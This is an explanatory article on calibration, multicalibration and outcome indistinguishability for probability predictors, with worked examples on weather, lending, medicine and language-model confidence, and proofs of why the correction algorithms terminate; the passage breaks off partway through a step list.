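# Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability: calibration relative to a supervisor's tests

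## What does it mean for a forecast to be calibrated, and why is that not enough?

Calibration is a standard for judging probability forecasts. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, about 20% of those given a 20% chance, and so on for every probability the forecaster uses. Meteorologists and statisticians have used calibration for decades, and machine-learning researchers now apply it to programs that predict disease, loan repayment or the correctness of their own answers.

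Computer scientists have built two stricter standards on calibration, multicalibration in 2018 and outcome indistinguishability in 2020. A multicalibrated predictor is calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, such as women, patients over sixty, and women over sixty. A predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability if no procedure in a chosen class can tell real outcomes from outcomes simulated with the predictor's probabilities. The choice of collection or class usually depends on what the person checking the predictor has the resources to compute and measure. Both standards therefore bear on how much a person can learn about a predictor more capable than they are.

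### Cases, outcomes and a probability nobody sees

Each case x, such as a patient, a day or an exam question, comes with recorded data. Its outcome y is 1 if the event in question happens and 0 if it does not. The true probability p*(x) is the chance that y = 1 given everything recorded about x. A predictor is a function p that gives each case a number p(x) between 0 and 1.

We want p to be close to p*. But as Gopalan and Hu (2025) explain in their survey, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, the data contain only outcomes, recorded as 0 or 1, and not p* itself. The definition of p* also doesn't assume that the world is random. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) allow p* to be exactly 0 or 1 for every case, and they note that observed outcomes cannot settle whether it is.

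Calibration compares p with the outcomes instead. Write E[y | p(x) = v] for the average outcome among the cases to which the predictor gives the value v. The predictor is calibrated if, for every value v that it uses,

E[y | p(x) = v] = v.

The cases that share a predicted value v form a level set of the predictor. Calibration constrains only the average over each level set, not the individual cases in it.

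Real predictors miss this target by some amount, and the usual measure of the miss is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE(p) = Σᵥ Pr[p(x) = v] · | E[y | p(x) = v] − v |

The formula adds up the gaps between the forecast and the average outcome on each level set, weighting each gap by the share of cases in that set. Here is a made-up record of 100 days.

| Forecast of rain | Days | Rainy days | Observed rate | Gap | Gap × share of days |
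|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 15 | 30% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.09, so the forecast differs on average by nine percentage points from the rate at which it rains on days with that forecast. These errors nearly cancel in the overall averages, because the forecaster was too low on the doubtful days and too high on the confident ones. The mean forecast over the 100 days is 46%, and it rained on 47 of them.

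ECE has two practical problems. First, many predictors hardly ever repeat a value, so analysts usually divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins and compare averages within each bin, the classical method that *V-ECE* (2026) describes. Second, a tiny change in the forecasts can change ECE a lot. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% every day and it rains on half the days, so the ECE is zero. If the forecaster instead gives 50.001% on the days that turn out wet and 49.999% on the days that turn out dry, the two level sets have observed rates of 100% and 0%, and the ECE rises to almost 0.5. Gopalan and Hu discuss several replacements that avoid this problem. None of them yet has every desirable property, and most people still report ECE.

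Calibration is useful because people can act on calibrated forecasts. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and going without one on a wet day has a loss of 0.9. Anyone who knew p* would carry the umbrella whenever p* was at least 0.1. Someone who has only calibrated forecasts should use the same threshold, as if the forecasts were the true probabilities. In their conference tutorial *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning*, Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026) prove an approximate version of this result. If the ECE is at most ε and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then treating the forecasts as true probabilities gives a payoff at most 2ε lower than any other rule for turning forecasts into actions. The comparison includes only rules that use the forecast alone, so it doesn't cover a doctor who can also see the patient.

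### Why a single probability escapes checking

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, and it rains. Because tomorrow happens only once, we can't tell from the outcome whether the true probability was 70%, 40% or 95%.

The natural remedy is to look at similar cases, but it is hard to decide which cases count as similar. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, retell a puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Ten of those present were Boy Scouts, of whom 9 paid, and three were Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred, a Canadian former Boy Scout, was there. The probability that he got in without paying is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the scouts, and about 33% based on the Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout, so there are no data for the class that uses everything known about him. A case belongs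 to many classes with different rates, and the data do not show which class is the right one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

Recording more about each case does not help. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid gives the example of an insurer that wants to know Sam's risk of dying within a year. The insurer can match Sam to other people by age, sex, smoking, diet and exercise. Each extra variable makes the matched group more like Sam but smaller, until only Sam is left. There is little evidence that the group's death rate settles to a stable figure along the way.

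Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) compare two worlds in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, a random half of all days, chosen before time began, are certain to be wet, and the rest are certain to be dry. A record of only the date and whether it rained looks the same in both worlds, but in the second, a 50% forecast is wrong by 50 percentage points every day.

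We can, however, check a model's average prediction over any large group by comparing it with the fraction of the group that had the outcome. If a model's predictions for 10,000 patients average 12% and 1,800 of the patients (18%) die, the model is wrong about some of them, though nobody can say which. Roth and colleagues say that a mismatch on a large reference class falsifies the model. A match means only that this comparison failed to refute the model, not that the model is right.

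### What reports and outcomes are enough to show

The idea of judging a forecaster entirely by such comparisons owes much to Dawid's earlier paper, *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). Dawid treated a probability forecast as an estimate of the event itself, not of an objective chance, so he didn't need to say what the "true" probability of rain on a given day was. The paper's main theorem concerns a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day, learns the next day whether it rained, and keeps these probabilities consistent with the laws of probability. An examiner chooses a test set of days by any rule, provided the decision to include a day uses only what the forecaster knew the day before. The forecaster must then assign probability 1 to the event that, over a long enough run, the average forecast on the test days will match the proportion of them on which it rained.

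So a clear mismatch on any test set of this kind is an event that the forecaster had in effect ruled out. Such a mismatch discredits the forecasts even if we don't know what the right ones would have been. The restriction on the examiner's rule is necessary because an examiner who could choose days after seeing the weather could pick only the dry ones and make every forecaster fail.

Dawid was uneasy about the result because it means a consistent forecaster must dismiss the possibility of being miscalibrated "however strong the evidence" to the contrary, and real forecasters are often miscalibrated. Consistency does not prevent miscalibration, since Oakes (1985) showed that for any consistent forecaster, some sequence of weather would make the observed rates drift away from the forecasts. The statistician Joseph Kadane, commenting on the 1982 paper, raised the more practical objection that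 the theorem is about infinite sequences, and no finite record strictly contradicts a statement about a limit. In practice, an examiner can only judge how improbable a record would be if the forecasts were right. If each of the twenty days with a 90% forecast in the table above had independently had a 90% chance of rain, 14 or fewer rainy days would come up about once in ninety tries, which is decent evidence against the forecaster. The 15 rainy days out of 50 at 20% are weaker evidence, since luck alone would produce that many or more about 6% of the time.

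These comparisons use only the forecasts, the outcomes, and whatever the examiner uses to pick the cases. In *Prequential probability*, Dawid and Vovk (1999) turned this into the principle that a criterion for assessing a forecaster should depend on the forecaster's strategy only through the forecasts actually issued. The score therefore does not depend on how the forecaster arrived at those forecasts, or on what the forecaster would have said if the weather had been different.

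Here, a supervisor is anyone who checks a predictor with limited computation, data and labels. A label is a recorded outcome, such as whether an answer was right or wrong. To check a language model's stated confidence, a supervisor needs only the stated percentages and a marked answer sheet, and doesn't have to find out what the model believes or whether it can be said to believe anything.

A supervisor who checks calibration sees only forecasts and outcomes, so the check can't show whether the forecaster reports what it believes. A statement is truthful if it agrees with the facts and honest if it agrees with what the speaker believes, so a sincere speaker may be mistaken and a liar may happen to say something true. Calibration is a weak form of truthfulness, because it requires stated probabilities to agree with the facts only on average. For example, a forecaster might privately put the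 chance of rain at 95% on half the days and 45% on the other half, but announce 70% every day. If the private figures are accurate, the announcements will be calibrated, even though none of them matches what the forecaster believes.

### How calibrated forecasts can be poor ones

Calibration is also easy to achieve. Dawid uses the example of 100 days that are alternately wet and dry. One forecaster ignores the weather and gives a 50% chance of rain every day. All 100 days fall in a single level set, and 50 of them are wet, so the ECE is zero. Another forecaster foresees the weather perfectly and gives 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, which also makes the ECE zero. In general, a predictor that gives every case the base rate, meaning the overall frequency of the event, is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling one case from another.

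Scoring forecasts by squared error as well, the average of (p(x) − y)², separates the constant forecaster, who gets 0.25, from the one with the crystal ball, who gets 0, but it does not give the supervisor a fixed target. Gopalan and Hu recall that expected squared error is the sum of two parts, the average squared distance between p and p*, and the scatter of the outcomes around p*. The supervisor observes only the total, so she cannot tell from the score alone whether a poor score comes from a poor predictor or a hard problem. If every day is a coin toss, the constant forecaster's 0.25 is all scatter and nobody could do better. If the wet days were fixed in advance, it is all distance from p*.

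Errors can also cancel inside a level set. Suppose a language model answers 100 questions, states 70% confidence in every answer, and gets 70 right. The ECE is zero. But 50 of the questions were about geography, where the model got 45 right, and 50 were about drug dosages, where it got 25 right. Its confidence was 20 points too low for geography and 20 points too high for dosages, and these errors cancel when the answers are pooled. Someone who relies on any answer with a stated confidence of at least 60% will rely on all 100, including the 50 dosage answers, half of which were wrong. Collina and colleagues give a clinical example with a wider gap, in which 50% of patients develop sepsis overall, but 80% of the women and 20% of the men do. A predictor that gives every patient 50% is calibrated, even though it is 30 points too low for the women and 30 points too high for the men.

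A large error on a small group may barely change the ECE, even when no errors cancel. Suppose a predictor is off by 30 percentage points for patients with an unusual medical history, who make up 2% of the total, and is calibrated for everyone else. Those patients add at most 0.006 to the ECE. Few supervisors would investigate such a small increase, but a 30-point error could lead to the wrong treatment for those patients.

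In each of these examples, comparing forecasts with outcomes within a subset of cases reveals the fault. On odd-numbered days, the constant forecaster still gives a 50% chance of rain, but it rained every time. Sorting the questions by subject shows the problem with the language model's confidence, and sorting the patients by sex shows the problem with the sepsis predictor. Dawid orders such comparisons from least to most strict: all days together, days that share a forecast, subsets fixed in advance, and finally every subset that an examiner could pick out using the forecaster's own information. Any two forecasters who meet the strictest standard using the same information must come to agree in the long run.

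A predictor that passed on every subset, down to subsets containing a single case, would have to equal p*, as Roth and colleagues observe. No supervisor can run all those tests with a finite record, because they require many observations of each possible case and most cases occur once. In practice, a supervisor has a test class, the set of groups or other checks the supervisor can run. The man who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated if the test class contains only "all days", but he fails if it also contains "odd-numbered days". Anyone who calls a predictor calibrated should therefore say which tests they mean.

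## What does multicalibration require, and how is it achieved?

Multicalibration is one way of choosing the tests that a predictor has to pass. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Multicalibration*, the published version of *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). They were concerned about fairness, because a model trained to minimize average error can do well on the majority and badly on everyone else, even if the training data are accurate.

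### Qualified borrowers in a disadvantaged group

Their example is a lender that trains a model to predict which applicants will repay. One group of applicants, S, is poorer on average than the rest. The model can keep its overall error low by predicting accurately for the majority and giving every member of S the same low probability of repaying.

For example, suppose S has 1,000 members, of whom 300 have a 90% chance of repaying and 700 have a 40% chance. A model that gives all of them the average, 55%, is perfectly calibrated on S, so a supervisor who checks calibration separately for S and for the majority finds nothing wrong. But a lender who requires a 70% chance of repayment will turn away the whole group, including the 300 people with a 90% chance of repaying.

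Requiring calibration on every subset of S would protect those 300 people, but only p* itself could meet that standard. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues motivate an intermediate standard with an example. After the model is in use, more loans come due, and an auditor finds a set of borrowers who repaid more often than the model predicted. The model's builders may have been lazy, or those borrowers may have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that we can't blame the builders for missing a set that nobody could have picked out efficiently from the data, but we can expect their model to be calibrated on every other set.

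So the collection consists of the groups that some limited kind of computation can identify, such as a short list of conditions or a small decision tree. This collection can be very large. If a lender records 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, the lender can define 77,520 groups by fixing the answers to four of them, and most of these groups overlap with many others. Multicalibration protects the 300 good borrowers if the records contain something that distinguishes them, such as a steady job and no missed payments. If the lender records only membership in S, multicalibration can't help them.

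Many other researchers define fairness by error rates, for example by requiring the same rate of false alarms in every group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues object that when an outcome is more common in one group than in another, even p* will generally have different error rates in the two. Their example is a company that predicts genetic disorders. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, so lowering the predicted risk for Ashkenazi customers just to equalize the error rates would be a mistake. Predicting from ancestry alone would also be a mistake. Multicalibration rules out both, provided the data and the collection of groups are rich enough. It doesn't correct for injustice in the outcomes themselves. If past discrimination has left a group with lower incomes, accurate predictions of repayment will reflect that, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues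 accept that a society may have good reason to favor the group anyway.

### The formal definitions

Let C be the collection of groups, and let α be a tolerance, such as 0.05. A predictor p is multiaccurate on C if, for every group S in C,

| E[y − p(x) | x ∈ S] | ≤ α.

Multiaccuracy requires the average prediction on each group to be within α of that group's average outcome. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defined this condition, and Kim, Ghorbani and Zou gave it its present name in *Multiaccuracy* (2018).

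A predictor is multicalibrated on C if the same comparison also holds within each level set. For every group S in C and every value v that the predictor uses,

| E[y | x ∈ S, p(x) = v] − v | ≤ α.

The original definition exempts up to a fraction α of each group, because a supervisor can't reliably estimate the average outcome on a level set with few members. For the same reason, the main theorems assume that every group in C contains at least a fraction γ of all cases.

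More recent work often handles small groups differently. Kanade (2026), in the lecture notes *Agnostic Learning, Multicalibration, and Omniprediction*, and Collina and colleagues multiply each group's calibration error by the group's share of the population:

Pr[x ∈ S] · (ECE of p on S) ≤ α for every S in C.

This version needs no minimum group size, but its guarantee weakens as groups get smaller. With α = 0.01, a group that makes up 20% of cases can have a calibration error of at most 5 percentage points, whereas a group that makes up 2% can have an error of up to 50 points. It would therefore allow the previous section's 30-point error for patients with an unusual medical history, who made up 2% of the total. The original definition with α = 0.05 and γ = 0.02 would rule that error out, as long as C included this group. Calling a predictor "multicalibrated" therefore tells us little unless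 we also know the collection, the tolerance and how small groups are treated.

Multicalibration implies multiaccuracy, with at most twice the tolerance under the original definition, but a multiaccurate predictor can be very poor. Kanade gives an example in which each case has three yes-or-no features, all eight combinations are equally common, and the outcome is the majority value of the three features. The tests can use only the first two features. The predictor flips the third feature and then predicts the majority with certainty. When the first two features agree, the majority is the value they share, so the prediction is right. When they disagree, the majority matches the third feature, which the predictor has flipped, so the prediction is always wrong. Half of the predictions are therefore wrong, yet the predictor is exactly multiaccurate, because in the cases where the first two features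 disagree, the outcome and the prediction are each 1 half the time. Checking level sets reveals the problem, because the outcome is 1 in only half of the cases given a probability of 100%.

### Correcting one patch at a time

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give an algorithm that makes a predictor multicalibrated by repeatedly searching for a place where the predictions are off on average and correcting them there. In the following outline, a patch is the set of members of one group whose predictions fall in the same narrow range.

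1. Give every case the prediction 1/2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of width α, and treat predictions in the same interval as equal.
2. Choose a group S and an interval, and find the patch of cases that belong to both. Skip it if it contains less than a fraction α² of S.
3. Compare the average prediction on the patch with the average outcome, estimated from labeled cases.
4. If they differ by more than α, shift every prediction in the patch by the difference, so that the averages match. If they differ by less than α/2, change nothing. (In between, the algorithm may do either.) Move any prediction that ends up below 0 or above 1 back to the nearest end of the range.
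5. Keep going through the groups and intervals until a full pass finds nothing to correct. Then replace all the predictions in each interval with their average.

The exceptions in the definition are necessary because the algorithm skips small patches in step 2. In each of the 1/α intervals, it skips less than a fraction α² of a group, so it skips at most a fraction α of the group in total. The averaging in step 5 can shift predictions slightly, so the final guarantee has a tolerance of 2α instead of α.

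Checking every group takes too long when the collection is huge, so the usual alternative is to have a learning algorithm search for a group on which the current predictions are too high or too low on average. Kim and colleagues use standard regression methods for this, including decision trees. The search is believed to be infeasible for some collections. A later section covers this problem and the number of labels needed.

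The groups overlap, so correcting one patch can undo an earlier correction, and it isn't obvious that the process ever ends. For example, raising the predictions for women may make them too high for patients over sixty, and lowering them for patients over sixty may make them too low for women again.

### Why the corrections come to an end

It does end, because every correction lowers the expected squared error by a definite amount. Aaron Roth's lecture notes, *Uncertain*, contain a short proof.

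Take a patch that contains a fraction m of all cases. Suppose that every prediction on it is v and that the average outcome is v*. The gap is d = v − v*. Before the correction, the expected squared error on the patch is

E[(v − y)²] = E[(d + v* − y)²] = d² + 2d · E[v* − y] + E[(v* − y)²].

The middle term is zero because v* is the average of y on the patch. After the correction the prediction is v*, so the squared error is just the last term, E[(v* − y)²]. The error on the patch has fallen by d², and since the patch is a fraction m of all cases, the overall squared error has fallen by

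m · d².

The fall is the same if the predictions on the patch vary a little and we shift them all by d. If the estimate of v* is off by e, the fall is m(d² − e²), so the correction still helps as long as this error is smaller than the gap.

Changing the predictions doesn't affect the scatter of the outcomes around p*, so the whole fall in squared error comes from its other part, the average squared distance between p and p*. A supervisor who can't measure this distance can therefore still work out how much a correction has reduced it.

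This limits the number of corrections. If every prediction starts at 1/2, the average squared distance from p* is at most 1/4, and it can't go below zero. The algorithm corrects only patches that contain at least a fraction α² of a group, and each group contains at least a fraction γ of all cases, so m is at least α²γ. The gap is at least α/2. With exact averages, each correction therefore reduces the squared distance by at least α²γ × α²/4 = α⁴γ/4, so the algorithm makes at most 1/(α⁴γ) corrections. Moving predictions that fall outside the range from 0 to 1 back into it only brings them closer to p*.

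For a tolerance of 0.1 and a minimum group size of 5%, the process makes at most 200,000 corrections, and it can make far fewer. Halving the tolerance multiplies this limit by 16. The limit doesn't depend on the number of groups, so a supervisor can add a million more of the same minimum size without raising it, although searching through them may take longer.

### An example with four kinds of question

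Suppose a language model answers long and short questions about medicine and law, and we want to predict whether each answer is correct. The four kinds of question are equally common. The model correctly answers 90% of long medical questions, 50% of short medical questions, 60% of long legal questions and 20% of short legal questions. The predictor starts by giving every answer a 55% chance of being correct, which is the overall average. The supervisor's collection has four groups: medicine, law, long and short.

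| Questions | True rate | Start | After correcting lengths | After correcting topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, long | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Medicine, short | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Law, long | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Law, short | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Average squared distance from the truth | | 0.0625 | 0.0225 | 0 |

At the start, the predictions are wrong by 0.35 in two cells and by 0.05 in the other two. The average squared distance from the truth is (0.35² + 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.35²)/4 = 0.0625.

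We first correct the predictions by question length. Long questions have an average true rate of (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75, so we raise their predictions from 0.55 to 0.75. Short questions have an average true rate of (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35, so we lower their predictions to 0.35. Each correction affects half of the cases and closes a gap of 0.2, which reduces the squared distance by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. Together, the two corrections reduce it to 0.0225.

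The predictor is now calibrated overall and on each length, but not on each topic. Among the answers with a prediction of 0.75, the medical ones are correct 90% of the time and the legal ones 60% of the time. Among the answers with a prediction of 0.35, the figures are 50% and 20%. We change the prediction on each of these four patches to the true rate. Every patch contains a quarter of the cases and has a gap of 0.15, so each correction reduces the squared distance by 0.25 × 0.15² = 0.005625. Together the four corrections remove the remaining 0.0225, and every prediction now equals the true rate.

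The tests covered long medical questions, an intersection that was not on the supervisor's list. After the first round, the predictor gave long and short questions different values, so testing medical questions within the 0.75 level set meant testing long medical questions. In general, each correction can split a level set, and the next tests apply within the new pieces.

Multiaccuracy wouldn't have been enough here. A predictor can have the right average for both topics and both lengths but still be wrong by 15 percentage points for every combination of topic and length. One such predictor gives 0.75 to long medical questions, 0.65 to short medical questions, 0.75 to long legal questions and 0.05 to short legal questions.

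Even with level sets, the tests don't always detect errors on intersections. Suppose instead that the true rates are 90% for long medical and short legal questions, and 10% for short medical and long legal questions. Medical, legal, long and short questions then all average 50%. A predictor that gives every answer 50% passes every test exactly, though it is 40 points from the true rate for every question. Because no test fails, no correction is made and the level set never splits. Adding a test for just one intersection, long medical questions, fixes this. The prediction for those questions rises to 90%, so the only medical questions still at 50% are the short ones. The next correction lowers them to 10%, and the tests on length then separate the two kinds of legal question in the same way.

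Later algorithms make many corrections at once. The method in *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (2023) fits a regression to the outcomes within each level set, replaces the predictions with the fitted values, rounds them to a grid, and repeats until the squared error stops falling. A single linear regression on topic and length would recover the true rates in the table, because each rate is 0.2, plus 0.3 if the question is medical, plus 0.4 if it is long.

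### How complicated does the predictor have to be?

The true probabilities, p*, might follow no simple rule. With 100 yes-or-no facts about each case, there are about 10³⁰ possible cases, and describing p* could require a table with an entry for each one. One might expect a predictor calibrated on a rich collection of groups to be nearly as complicated.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that it doesn't have to be. They measure complexity by the size of a circuit, meaning the number of elementary operations in a fixed network that computes the answer. Suppose that for every group in C, a circuit of size at most s can decide whether a case belongs to it, and that every group contains at least a fraction γ of all cases. Then for any p* whatsoever, there is a predictor that is multicalibrated on C with tolerance α and has a circuit of size

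O(s / (α⁴γ)).

The O means "at most a constant multiple of", where the constant doesn't depend on s, α or γ. The bound grows when the groups take more work to recognize (larger s), when the tolerance is stricter (smaller α), or when the collection includes smaller groups (smaller γ).

The bound follows from how the algorithm builds the predictor. The predictor is a list of instructions of the form "if the case belongs to this group and its current prediction is in this interval, add this amount". Each instruction needs one membership test of size s and a little arithmetic. By the stopping argument, the list has at most about 1/(α⁴γ) instructions, so the predictor's total size is at most about s/(α⁴γ).

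The formula does not include p*. How hard it is to pass depends on the tests and not on how complicated the world is, because simple tests can detect only fairly simple errors. In the example where all four groups averaged 50%, predicting 0.5 for everyone was enough to achieve multicalibration.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable predictor of this size exists. To find one, somebody still has to collect the outcomes and search for the patches that need correcting.

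### Why multicalibration does not cost accuracy

The algorithm can start from the predictions of any existing model instead of from 1/2. It needs only those predictions and some labeled cases, not access to the model's inner workings. Every correction lowers the squared error, so the corrected model's squared error is no higher than the original's, apart from a small increase due to rounding. Kanade shows that rounding predictions to a grid with spacing δ adds at most 2δ to the squared distance from p*.

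Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any set H of predictors, such as all small decision trees, there is a multicalibrated predictor whose expected squared error is less than 6α above that of the best predictor in H. If circuits of size s can compute both the predictors in H and membership in the groups, then this multicalibrated predictor has a circuit of size O(s/(α⁴γ)).

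This works by treating the level sets of the existing predictors as extra groups. Suppose a hospital's model gives a set of patients a 70% chance of sepsis. A single prediction for the whole set has the lowest squared error when it equals the fraction who develop sepsis. If that fraction is 70%, the model's squared error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Now suppose a new predictor is calibrated within that set and gives half of these patients 50% and the other half 90%. Its squared error is the average of 0.5 × 0.5 and 0.9 × 0.1, which is 0.17. If the new predictor doesn't separate the patients at all, calibration still forces it to give them their true average, so its error is no worse than the old model's. The same argument applies to each level set of the old model, so the new predictor does at least as well overall.

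The theorem also implies that if making a model multicalibrated changes its predictions a lot, the changes must have brought them substantially closer to p* on average. The paper concludes that there is "no fairness-utility tradeoff" in its setting. Rules that equalize error rates can have such a tradeoff, because they sometimes require predictions to move away from p*.

A lower squared error can still come with more wrong yes-or-no decisions in some group, because predictions can cross the cutoff in the wrong direction. Kim and colleagues designed their correction method to limit this harm. It searches all cases together, then separately searches those the original model put above 50% and those it put below. They prove that if the original model makes few mistakes on a group that the search method can identify, the corrected model can't make many more.

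These guarantees concern averages over the whole population, or estimates close enough to them. In a small set of labeled cases, some apparent gaps are due to chance, and correcting them makes the model worse. In the simulations in *Multicalibration Boosting*, Ye and Li (2026) found that continuing to remove group errors eventually raised the prediction error. They recommend using separate validation data to help choose corrections, and stopping early.

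Accuracy doesn't guarantee multicalibration, either. Ye and Li also compared a random forest, which combines many decision trees, with a simple linear model on simulated data. The random forest often had lower squared error overall but larger average errors on particular groups.

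## What does outcome indistinguishability add, and how much does access to the model matter?

The tests for multicalibration compare an average prediction with an average outcome. A supervisor might want to check a predictor in other ways, such as running it on invented cases or reading its code. Outcome indistinguishability (OI), which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2020, covers all of these checks with one definition. They found that a supervisor who sees the predictions can make essentially the same checks as the multicalibration tests, and that being able to query the predictor as well sometimes allows much stronger ones.

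### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

Suppose a program predicts the probability p(x) that patient x will survive for five years after a cancer diagnosis. We can simulate an outcome ỹ for that patient by tossing a coin that comes up 1 (survival) with probability p(x). Now we make two piles of files, each containing data on patients from the same population. Files in the real pile also include the patient's actual outcome, while those in the simulated pile include a simulated one. If p were equal to p*, nobody could do better than guess which pile a file came from.

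A distinguisher is a procedure A that takes a file and outputs 0 or 1. A predictor satisfies OI for a class of distinguishers, with tolerance ε, if for every A in the class

| Pr[A(x, y) = 1] − Pr[A(x, ỹ) = 1] | ≤ ε.

The left-hand side is the distinguisher's advantage. If A outputs 1 for smokers who survived, and they make up 12% of the real files and 15% of the simulated ones, its advantage is 0.03. A distinguisher can also output numbers other than 0 and 1, in which case we compare its average output on the real and simulated files. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022), for example, uses distinguishers that output the difference in loss between two decision rules.

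The idea comes from cryptography and complexity theory. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a long one. No efficient procedure outputs 1 noticeably more often on the long string than on a truly random one, so programs can safely use it as if it were random. In a commentary on Dwork and colleagues' paper, the computer scientist Oded Goldreich describes the basic form of OI as this standard notion of indistinguishability, restricted to two distributions that agree on x and differ only in the outcome.

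An OI predictor may replace complicated deterministic laws with coin tosses, whereas a pseudorandom generator does the reverse, replacing something random with something almost entirely deterministic. Suppose that half of all patients are certain to survive and the other half are certain to die, but no efficient procedure can predict better than chance which patients will survive. A predictor that gives everyone a 50% chance then passes every efficient distinguisher, even though it is off by 50 percentage points for every patient.

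### From groups to distinguishers and back

In its basic form, where the distinguisher receives only x and an outcome, OI is equivalent to multiaccuracy. The proof is short.

Start with a group S, and let A output 1 when x is in S and y = 1. On real files, A outputs 1 with probability Pr[x ∈ S] · E[y | x ∈ S]. On simulated files, the outcome is 1 with probability p(x), so A outputs 1 with probability Pr[x ∈ S] · E[p(x) | x ∈ S]. The difference is

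advantage of A = Pr[x ∈ S] · | E[y | x ∈ S] − E[p(x) | x ∈ S] |.

The advantage is therefore the group's share of all cases times its bias, the gap between its average prediction and its average outcome. If smokers make up 20% of patients and their predictions are 10 percentage points too high on average, the advantage is 0.02. If every group in the collection contains at least a fraction γ of all cases, a predictor that satisfies OI with tolerance αγ is multiaccurate with tolerance α.

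Now start with a distinguisher A. Run it on each case twice, once with the outcome 1 and once with the outcome 0. Let S₁ be the set of cases where it outputs 1 for the outcome 1, and S₀ the set where it outputs 1 for the outcome 0. For example, if A outputs 1 for smokers who died and non-smokers who survived, then S₁ is the non-smokers and S₀ is the smokers. Real and simulated files differ in how often a member of S₁ has the outcome 1, and the difference is the size of S₁ times its bias. The same holds for members of S₀ with the outcome 0, because a group whose share of 1s is ten points too high has a share of 0s that is ten points too low. So

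advantage of A ≤ Pr[x ∈ S₁] · bias(S₁) + Pr[x ∈ S₀] · bias(S₀).

A predictor that is multiaccurate on all of these groups with tolerance ε/2 therefore satisfies OI with tolerance ε. No matter how a distinguisher combines a patient's data with an outcome, it can't detect anything that two comparisons of averages wouldn't also reveal. Deciding whether a case belongs to S₁ or S₀ takes one run of A, so the groups are about as easy to compute as the distinguisher.

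Basic OI has the same gaps as multiaccuracy, which the previous section described. Suppose every patient has a 50% chance of surviving, but the predictor gives each of them either 0% or 100%, according to a rule that looks random. On any large group that a simple procedure can pick out, the predictions and the outcomes both average about 50%, so every simple distinguisher fails. But a distinguisher that also receives the prediction p(x) can output 1 for patients who had a prediction of 100% and survived. These patients make up about half of the simulated files and only a quarter of the real ones.

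If distinguishers also receive p(x), the same translation works among cases with the same prediction. For a group S and a predicted value v, let A output 1 when x is in S, p(x) = v and y = 1. Its advantage is the share of cases in S with prediction v, times the gap between v and their average outcome. Multicalibration limits this gap for every group and every value, so it is equivalent to OI with distinguishers that receive the prediction. If distinguishers receive the prediction and the outcome but not the patient's data, OI is equivalent to ordinary calibration.

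However, guaranteeing multicalibration through OI requires a much smaller tolerance. If the predictor uses m different values and the minimum group size is γ, Dwork and colleagues need an OI tolerance of α²γ/m to guarantee multicalibration with tolerance α. With α = 0.1, a minimum group size of 5% and ten predicted values, that is 0.00005, or one file in 20,000. It is this small because their definition of multicalibration still counts a patch with only 0.05% of all cases, and a 10-point error on such a patch barely changes how often any distinguisher outputs 1. In the other direction, multicalibration with tolerance ε/4 is enough to guarantee OI with tolerance ε.

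*Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extends OI to outcomes with more than two possible values, such as the length of a hospital stay. A single probability determines the whole distribution of a yes-or-no outcome, but it isn't enough to simulate a length of stay. Suppose a predictor gives a mean and a variance for each patient, and we simulate stays from a bell curve with those values. If the distribution of real stays is far from a bell curve, some efficient distinguisher will tell real stays from simulated ones, whatever means and variances the predictor gives.

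### What a medical board can inspect

Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access and illustrate them with a medical board that audits a survival predictor. The board receives patient files and has to tell real outcomes from simulated ones.

With no access, the board receives files that contain only each patient's data and outcome. With sample access, each file also shows the program's prediction for that patient. With oracle access, the board can also run the program on any other patient, real or invented, but can't see how it works. With code access, the board also receives the program's code. Each level includes the abilities of the levels before it, since a board with the code can run the program, and a board that can run the program can get the prediction for any patient in its files.

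Queries to the program help the board only if it can choose them after it sees the file. Suppose instead that the board can study the program for as long as it likes, but must summarize its findings in a short note and give up access before it receives any files. Cryptographers call this a lunchtime attack, after an intruder who uses somebody's computer while they are at lunch. Dwork and colleagues prove that such a board has no advantage over one with sample access, as long as the class of sample-access distinguishers includes a version with each possible note built in. A predictor that passes all of those versions also passes the one with the note that the board wrote.

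### How large a predictor has to be

At every level, some predictor passes, and its size need not depend on how complicated p* is. Dwork and colleagues prove this with a method similar to the correction algorithm for multicalibration. The predictor starts by giving everyone 1/2, and then we repeat three steps:

1. Find a distinguisher with an advantage greater than ε, and stop if there isn't one.
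2. Suppose it outputs 1 more often on real files. Raise p(x) by half the advantage wherever the distinguisher outputs 1 only for the outcome 1, and lower p(x) by the same amount wherever it outputs 1 only for the outcome 0. If it outputs 1 more often on simulated files, do the reverse.
3. Move any prediction below 0 or above 1 back to the nearest end of the range.

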